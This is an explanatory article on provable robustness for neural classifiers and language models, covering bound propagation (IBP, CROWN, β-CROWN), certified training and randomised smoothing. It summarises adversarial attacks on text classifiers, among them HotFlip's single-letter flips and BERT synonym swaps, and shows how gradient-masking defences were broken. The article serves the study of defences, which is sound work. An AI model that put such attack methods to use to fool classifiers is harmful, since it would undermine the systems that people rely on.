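# Provable robustness for language models by interval bounds and randomised smoothing

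## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input, within a set of changes fixed in advance, can alter a trained machine-learning model's decision on that input. Researchers developed most methods for producing these proofs in computer vision and later adapted them to models that process text. The proofs are useful in both fields because a small change to an input can alter the model's decision.

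### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found an altered image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They called such inputs adversarial examples. In one batch, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes of about 0.06 left none.

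The best-known image case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They computed the gradient of the network's error, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the error, and then moved every value by .007 in the harmful direction. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The network's label for the picture changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). They attributed the change to many small effects adding up. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift its output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so steps of .007 can shift such a unit's output by about 1,050 times its average weight size.

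Changing a single letter can change a text classifier's prediction. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. One item described the Soweto township marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier assigned it to World with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier assigned it to Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Such edits had little effect on human annotators, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered items.

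Correctly spelled text can also fool a model. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced influential words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changed. On IMDB film reviews, this cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing an average of 6.1% of the words. The problem is still open. In its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute NIST describes AI and machine-learning systems as technologies that "remain vulnerable to attacks".

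### The property a certificate proves

Write x for an input, f(x) for the model's decision on it, and S(x) for the set of all inputs that an attacker could put in its place, x itself included. A certificate at x is a proof that

**for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).**

The set S(x) describes the threat model, which is the changes an attacker can make to x. For images, S(x) is usually a ball around x. Two common choices are the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε, and the ℓ2 ball, which contains every image within Euclidean distance ε of the original. For text, S(x) might contain every sentence made by replacing words in x with listed synonyms.

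S(x) is usually too large to check one member at a time. If each word in a twenty-word sentence can stay as it is or be replaced by one of four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ variants, about 95 trillion, and a proof has to cover them all at once. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, frames the task as a minimisation. A classifier scores each label and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus a rival's, and the task is to find its smallest value over S(x). If that value is positive for every rival, the decision cannot change.

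A proven positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to certify an input, so the exact minimum is not needed. If the true minimum is 0.8, a method that can prove it is at least 0.3 certifies the input, but a cruder method that can prove only that it is at least −0.2 does not, even though the input is robust.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack searches S(x) for an adversarial example, a member that changes the decision. If the search succeeds, no certificate can exist for x. If it fails, S(x) may still contain an adversarial example. Worst-case robustness is the share of test inputs for which S(x) contains no adversarial example. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on it, and certificates give a lower bound.

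Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 test inputs and a verifier certifies 45 of the others. Worst-case robustness then lies between 45% and 70%, because the status of the remaining 25 inputs is unknown. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) bounds the worst-case robustness of language models from both sides in this way, using attacks with full access to the defended model to get the upper bound.

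*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how far an upper bound can mislead in computer vision. It re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. None came with a proof, but their designers claimed robustness against attackers who know the whole network. Strong attacks on images follow the gradient to find adversarial examples. Seven of the nine defences did well because the gradient had become useless for this search, even though the adversarial examples still existed.

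One of these defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random transformations and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, a step function with no usable gradient. The attackers ran the network unchanged and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, this defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

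Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, each under the threat model that its designers had chosen. Their attacks were adaptive, meaning that they built each one after the defence was fully specified and used everything they knew about it. They could not overturn the claims of the two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, but the figures for those two are also upper bounds. Their study left out two papers from the same conference that offered proofs. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) traces the interest in certificates to this "arms race", in which each new defence seemed to prompt an attack strong enough to beat it.

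### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Most threat models have a size, such as ε for pixels or the number of replaced words. The certified radius at an input is the largest size for which the certificate holds. If the method is sound, this radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is usually unknown. A crude method may certify a radius much smaller than that distance.

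Certified accuracy uses these radii to score a model on a whole test set. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) defines certified accuracy at radius ε as the fraction of test inputs for which the model provably gives the true label everywhere within ε of the input. The table shows an invented test set of five film reviews, with the radius measured in replaced words.

| Review | True label | Model's label | Certified radius | Counts at 0 | Counts at 1 | Counts at 2 | Counts at 3 |
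|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | positive | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | negative | negative | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | positive | negative | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| D | negative | negative | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| E | positive | positive | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Certified accuracy** | | | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

At radius 0 the attacker can change nothing, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As the radius grows, it can only fall or stay the same. Review C has the largest certified radius of the five reviews, but it never counts towards certified accuracy because the model's answer is wrong. A certified accuracy can be interpreted only with its radius and the kind of change allowed, since 60% at one replaced word can't be compared with 60% at a pixel change of .007.

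### Soundness, completeness and chance

The model classifies review D correctly, but the certified radius is zero. Either replacing a single word can change the model's answer, or no such replacement does and the method was too crude to prove it. The table doesn't show which is true, and whether the verifier can determine this depends on its design.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A complete verifier would resolve the doubt about D, but Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm therefore grows unmanageably with the size of the network. Approximating the radius is also hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm with a manageable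 (polynomial) running time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. Methods for larger networks therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. They certify fewer inputs than a complete verifier would, so an uncertified input is not necessarily vulnerable.

Certificates are also either deterministic or probabilistic. Bound propagation computes limits on every value inside the network and yields deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty. Randomised smoothing usually yields probabilistic certificates, because it estimates the model's average behaviour from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. A procedure that issues probabilistic certificates has a small chance α of certifying an input that is not robust.

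α limits how often the verifier's random sampling leads it to certify an input that is not robust. With α at 0.1%, a procedure run on 1,000 such inputs would wrongly certify at most about one of them on average. When a certificate is correct, no attack within S(x) succeeds, however many the attacker tries, so α does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through.

### What a language model computes

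A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It represents each token by a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers contain self-attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Delattre and Cao write self-attention as softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) · XW_V, where each row of the matrix X is one token's vector. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V contain learned weights, √d is a scaling factor, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program selects one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again,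 repeating until the reply is complete.

When a language model serves as a classifier, f(x) is a single label and the definition of a certificate applies directly. A generated reply is harder to certify because it consists of hundreds of successive token choices, any of which could change harmlessly. To certify a reply, one must first define the decision the certificate covers, such as whether the reply contains a particular kind of content.

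### What the proof leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and that what users expect from the word "guaranteed" can itself create risks.

A certificate covers only the inputs in S(x). A proof for two replaced words gives no assurance about three, or about one inserted word. A classifier certified against every synonym swap that Jin and colleagues use could still fail when "mood" is misspelled as "mooP". Whoever defines S(x) is guessing which changes attackers will make, and attackers can make others.

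The other limit is that a certificate can hold for a wrong decision. For review C, it proves that the model will keep giving the wrong answer after any four replacements. Certified accuracy excludes such cases on a test set, where the true labels are known. Inputs to a deployed model come without labels, so a certificate computed there shows only that the decision is stable.

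## Bound propagation in image classifiers

To certify an image, a verifier must prove that the correct label's margin over every other label stays positive throughout S(x). Bound propagation does this by using the limits on each layer's values to compute limits on the next layer's. The methods below range from very fast and loose to slow and exact, and a network with two input pixels is enough to show the difference.

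Call the pixels x₁ and x₂, on a scale where 0 is mid-grey. Two hidden neurons compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each then applies a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With h₁ and h₂ for the results, the correct label's margin over its rival is

**f = 1 − h₁ − h₂.**

The original image is (0, 0), where the margin is 1, and the attacker may move each pixel by up to ε. The maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2ε, so the smallest margin is 1 − 2ε and the image is robust at every ε below 0.5. Nobody can work out that minimum by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so a useful test of a method is how close the largest ε it certifies here comes to 0.5.

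### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower limit l and one upper limit u for each neuron. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule as

**lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b**
**upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b**

where W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to zero and W⁻ is W with its positive weights set to zero. A positive weight gives its smallest result when its input is smallest, and a negative weight when its input is largest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits.

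With ε = 0.4, the calculation for the small network runs as follows.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| f = 1 − h₁ − h₂ | 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

The lower limit on the margin is negative, so IBP can't certify the image, although the true minimum is 0.2. For a general ε the lower limit is 1 − 4ε. IBP therefore certifies the image only for ε below 0.25, half the true distance.

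Interval bound propagation is attractive because it needs little compute. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. A linear layer turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

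### Why intervals loosen

The value z₁ reaches 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.4, and z₂ reaches 0.8 only when x₂ is −0.4, so no single image can produce both maxima. The interval rule still adds the two worst cases because it treats the neurons as independent.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin isolate the effect by keeping the same weights and removing the ReLU. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. IBP first bounds y₁ and y₂ each by [−2, 2], then adds these intervals to get [−4, 4], which is twice the true width.

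The error compounds with depth. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the interval widths grow as ρᵏ after k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W| in absolute value. For the weights above, ρ is 2. Stacking ten such layers, again without ReLUs, multiplies each input by 32, so the true range is [−32, 32], while the interval rule returns [−1024, 1024]. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, using intervals in place of tighter limits for some of the inner neurons. This changed the final lower bounds by up to 5.64 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 on one with six layers. The looser bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by 792 is too loose to certify robustness.

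### Replacing each ReLU by two lines

To preserve the dependence between neurons, the bounds must be functions of the pixels. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which computes such bounds by linear relaxation, enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines.

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged. If u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs any approximation. When l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses

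**αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)**, with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. CROWN sets the lower line's slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU output with the upper line if the output's coefficient is negative and the lower line if it is positive. It then writes each z in terms of the previous layer and repeats the procedure until only pixels remain. This gives a bound f(x) ≥ a·x + c that holds for every image in the set. The minimum of a·x + c over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

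In the small network l is −2ε and u is 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε, and

**f ≥ 1 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − x₁ ≥ 1 − 3ε.**

The pixel x₂ cancels, as it does in the exact sum z₁ + z₂. CROWN certifies the image for every ε below one third, while IBP certifies it only for ε below one quarter.

This precision takes more computation, because CROWN needs l and u for each unstable neuron before it can set the lines, and it has to run the backward pass for every layer. For m layers of n neurons, the time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could still bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They found each image's certified radius by binary search over ε. The radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forced both lines to have the same slope. CROWN also works with curved activation functions such as tanh and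 the sigmoid, since it needs only a line above the curve and a line below it.

### Tuning the slopes

Choosing α by area can make the bound far too loose. Suppose the small network has a second rival label, over which the correct label's margin is g = 0.5 + h₁ + h₂. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, g never falls below 0.5. The two ends of each neuron's range are equally far from zero, so CROWN's rule picks α = 1, and the bound becomes g ≥ 0.5 + z₁ + z₂ = 0.5 + 2x₁. Its minimum is 0.5 − 2ε, which is negative when ε exceeds 0.25. Setting α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.5, at every ε. IBP does too, so an untuned linear bound is not always better than an interval.

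Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the slopes adjustable in *Fast and Complete*, a method now called α-CROWN. Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can raise the lower bound by gradient ascent, and the result is sound even if the optimisation stops early.

Tight bounds had usually been computed by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity exactly under linear constraints. A linear program encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle by requiring the output to be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the upper line. If every neuron's range stays fixed, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues showed that α-CROWN can do better in practice, because changing the slopes in early layers also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which brings their upper lines closer to the ReLU. A linear program needs fixed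 ranges, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Bounding with α-CROWN on a graphics processor was also roughly 10 to 100 times faster than linear programming.

### The barrier for relaxing one neuron at a time

Tuning the slopes does not improve the bound for the first rival, because the ranges of z₁ and z₂ are already exact and the bound on f uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope. The full linear program also gives a bound of 1 − 3ε.

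The obstacle appears at the image (ε, 0), where z₁ and z₂ both equal ε. The real network outputs h₁ = h₂ = ε, a total of 2ε. Under the triangle relaxation, each output can be as high as 1.5ε, and because the triangle constrains each neuron separately, both can reach that value at once, for a total of 3ε. The triangle can't be tightened for a single neuron because it is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier, citing a 2019 analysis by Salman and colleagues.

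Verifiers can overcome the barrier by constraining several neurons together. In the small network, the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε would close the gap. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN certified 16.0% of 1,000 test images, while PRIMA, the strongest joint method tested, certified 51.0%. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% could be certified, so PRIMA achieved about half of the largest possible improvement over CROWN.

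### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound also gets past the barrier, by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, because that neuron's ReLU is exactly linear in each case. It bounds the margin in both cases, closes any case with a positive lower bound, and splits another neuron in any case that remains.

The small network has two unstable neurons and therefore at most four cases.

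| Case | Margin | Smallest value the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − 2x₁ | 1 − 2ε |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 2ε |
| z₁ < 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 1 − 2ε |
| z₁ < 0 and z₂ < 0 | 1 | 1 |

Branch-and-bound certifies the image for every ε below 0.5, which is the exact answer.

Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound is incomplete if it relies on bound propagation alone, even after it has split every neuron. In each case, bound propagation replaces every ReLU with the linear function that applies there, but it ignores the sign conditions that define the case. Suppose one neuron computes s and another computes s − 0.5. No image satisfies both s < 0 and s − 0.5 ≥ 0, yet the verifier may still compute a negative margin for this empty case. It then has no neurons left to split and can neither rule out the case nor find a counterexample in it.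 To fix this, Xu and colleagues used a linear program to detect empty cases, but called it only when the search got stuck.

The method of Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN, builds the conditions into the bound and so removes the need for the linear program. In a case where z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the margin, with β at least 0. Every image in the case makes βz non-negative, so f − βz is never larger than f, and a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on f. In a case where z < 0, the method adds βz for the same reason. An optimiser then tunes every β along with the slopes. For the empty case above, using the same β for both conditions gives

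**f + βs − β(s − 0.5) = f + 0.5β,**

which rises without limit as β grows. No real margin can do that, so the verifier concludes that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

The new verifier was much faster than a search based on linear programs. In a test on one classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each verifier had an hour for each of 100 properties. The search based on linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties, while the new verifier took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%.

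Stopping the search early also gives a strong incomplete verifier. The hardest test used a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits that was trained on adversarial examples but not for certification. With ε at 0.3 of the pixel range, CROWN certified 1.0% of 200 images. A method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, certified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, placed first in the annual verification contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

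Exhaustive search can also find adversarial examples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which a gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no successful change of size 0.1. An exhaustive search found one that made the network label the digit a two.

### The cost of certainty

A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a quadrillion at k = 50. Good bounds close most branches early, but not on every network.

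In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a complete verifier called Reluplex and proved that verification is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three alternatives each. The reduction turns any such list into a verification problem of manageable size, so a fast algorithm for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex could take several hours to find the nearest adversarial example for one input to a network with 300 neurons.

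The theorem is about the worst case over all networks, but how hard a particular network is to verify depends heavily on how many of its neurons are unstable and how loose its bounds are. Both depend on the weights, which a developer can influence during training.

### Training a network to suit the bounds

Certified training makes the bounds part of what the network learns. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low score. Gowal and colleagues added a second loss, computed from the worst scores that IBP allows. For each training image they set the true label's score to its lower limit and every other label's score to its upper limit, and then computed the loss on those scores. The total is

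**L = κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).**

The worst-case loss is at least as large as any loss an attacker within the radius could cause, so reducing it improves the certificate directly.

Applied naively, this made training unstable. Gowal and colleagues had to start with ε at zero, where the two losses are identical, and raise it slowly to the target radius. They also started κ at 1, so that the network first learned to classify, and gradually lowered it to ½. A target radius larger than the one used in testing sometimes gave better results. On a small MNIST network, their method took 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training. Wong and colleagues' certified method, which uses linear relaxation, took two minutes.

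The table converts their 2018 error rates into accuracies. The exact solver is a mixed-integer program, which is a complete method. They ran it for up to ten minutes per image before falling back on a linear program. Images that neither program resolved count as uncertified.

| Images | Radius ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, IBP training | Certified accuracy, IBP alone | Certified accuracy, exact solver |
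|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35% | 98.94% | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.34% | 70.16% | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.34% | 49.49% | 31.56% | 32.04% |

In three of the four rows, the crudest verifier, IBP alone, comes within a percentage point of the exact solver. Intervals are too loose to be useful for most networks, as the shift of 792 showed, but training moved these networks' weights to values for which intervals are nearly exact. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 left 34.77% of images correctly classified, so its worst-case robustness lies between the certified 32.04% and 34.77%. This range is much narrower than attacks and certificates usually give.

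Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The loss is about one percentage point on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the certified network misclassifies half of these images, compared with a sixth for an ordinarily trained network. At 2/255, the slower method of Wong and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 53.89%, almost four points higher than interval bounds did.

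The gap was wider on harder images. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 8 million parameters on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 was 6.13%, and its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for ordinary training. Always guessing the same class would score 0.1%, so the certified accuracy is well above that baseline, but the network is of little use as a classifier.

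### When rounding breaks a proof

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most network values in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and round after every operation. This rounding creates two gaps between the theorem and the running system.

The first gap is in the verifier, where rounding can push a lower bound up and make a slightly negative margin appear slightly positive. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed the same CROWN bounds on one graphics processor and then split across two, and the results differed by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A difference that small matters only when a bound is very close to zero, but an optimiser or an attacker can search for such cases. A verifier can avoid this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that each computed interval still contains the true one.

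Rounding can also invalidate a proof when the network runs. A contrived example is a margin that adds 16,777,216 to a pixel value and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the result is the pixel value, so a verifier can prove that the margin is at least 0.5 for every pixel value between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above 16,777,216 are two units apart, so the addition rounds away the pixel value and the margin comes out as 0. The bound proved for exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the running program.

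A certificate for the deployed program must therefore cover the rounding in both calculations. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce each competing team's description of its own tool. The developers of PyRAT, which placed third, say that it maintains floating-point soundness. The α,β-CROWN team lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic as options but does not claim floating-point soundness in its entry.

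## Randomised smoothing in image classifiers

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the input, and computes a certificate from the vote shares. This calculation does not use the network's weights, so extra layers do not loosen the bound as they do in interval bound propagation. However, the certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability.

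### The smoothed model

Take any base model f. To classify an image x, add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and ask which label f is most likely to give the result. The smoothed model g returns that label:

**g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is the noise.**

Call the winning label A and its probability p_A, the clean probability. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every image within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

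**R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).**

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f labels 80% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The radius is then 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or 0.53. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 steps in an image file each.

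Before 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues had introduced the method under the name PixelDP, with a guarantee based on differential privacy, and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

### Why the worst base model is a half-space

In the two-label case, an attacker moves the image a distance d, from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and A keeps its majority if f gives A on more than half of them. The verifier has only p_A, the probability that f gives A on noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst model consistent with p_A, the one that gives A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

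Choosing such a model means choosing the set of images that it labels A. The set must hold a share p_A of the old distribution and as little as possible of the new one, so it should contain the images z for which the new density is smallest relative to the old. For two Gaussians with the same σ, that ratio is

**new density / old density = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²)).**

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The images with the lowest ratios therefore fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other set with the same old probability replaces part of this half-space with images that have higher ratios, so its new probability cannot be lower. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 to find the most powerful test for telling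 two distributions apart.

The rest is a short calculation. Around the old centre, δ·(z − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σd, so the half-space that holds a share p_A ends at σdΦ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the centre by δ raises the mean to d². The share of the new copies that falls in the half-space is then

**p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).**

For any base model with clean probability p_A, the probability of label A after the attack is at least p_adv. If p_A is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and the attacker moves the image by a distance d of 0.5, the base model still gives label A to at least 61% of the noisy copies of the moved image. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius for two labels.

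With more labels, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ), by the same argument. Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ, and solving for d gives the general formula.

The radius R cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because for every δ longer than R, the half-space model is consistent with the observed probabilities and its smoothed prediction changes. A particular network may still be robust to much larger perturbations. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base model whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The formula is exact for a two-class linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged.

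The argument does not require Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues define p_adv for any noise distribution as the smallest value the smoothed model can take on any input the attacker can produce. Ranking inputs by their likelihood ratio gives a bound on p_adv that reproduces the Gaussian formula and also works when the noise masks or replaces tokens.

### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues estimates it from random copies. It has four steps:

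1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
2. Run f on a much larger fresh sample, usually 100,000 copies, and count how often it gives A.
3. Convert the count into a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower limit exceeds one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower limit). Otherwise abstain.

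The second sample has to be fresh because the label that came first in the first sample may have done so partly by luck, so reusing that count would overstate the label's probability. The algorithm sets p_B to one minus the lower limit, as though every remaining vote went to a single rival. In the cat and dog example, this would reduce the radius from 0.53 to 0.42 before allowing for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because in practice the runner-up usually took most of the remaining votes.

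Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n copies received label A, the lower limit on p_A is the value of p at which a count of k or more would occur with probability α. If the true p_A were below that limit, such a count would be even less likely. When all n copies received label A, the condition becomes pⁿ = α, so the limit is α^(1/n).

When all 100,000 copies agree and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the algorithm certifies a radius of about 1.9. No image can get a larger radius at these settings, even if the base model gives label A to every possible input. More sampling raises this maximum slowly, from 1.6 with 10,000 copies to about 2.2 with a million. If just 1% of the 100,000 copies disagree, the radius falls to about 1.1.

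Prediction needs far fewer noisy copies of each picture than certification does, because it only has to find the winning label. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction, was right 65% of the time, and abstained on 12% of the pictures because no label was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The theorem does not stop an attacker from making the classifier abstain. A change slightly shorter than R can leave A's probability barely above one half. The ideal smoothed model still returns A, but a vote of 100 copies cannot separate A from its rival, so the classifier abstains. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of their theorem could certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead.

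### Choosing the noise level

The two-pixel network used above to compare bound propagation methods also shows the effect of σ. It gives the correct label when h₁ + h₂ is less than 1. The original image is (0, 0), and the nearest image with the other label is (0.5, 0), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The table gives the radius at the original image for three noise levels.

| σ | Clean probability p_A | Radius if p_A were known | Typical radius from 100,000 copies |
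|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | almost exactly 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.547 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

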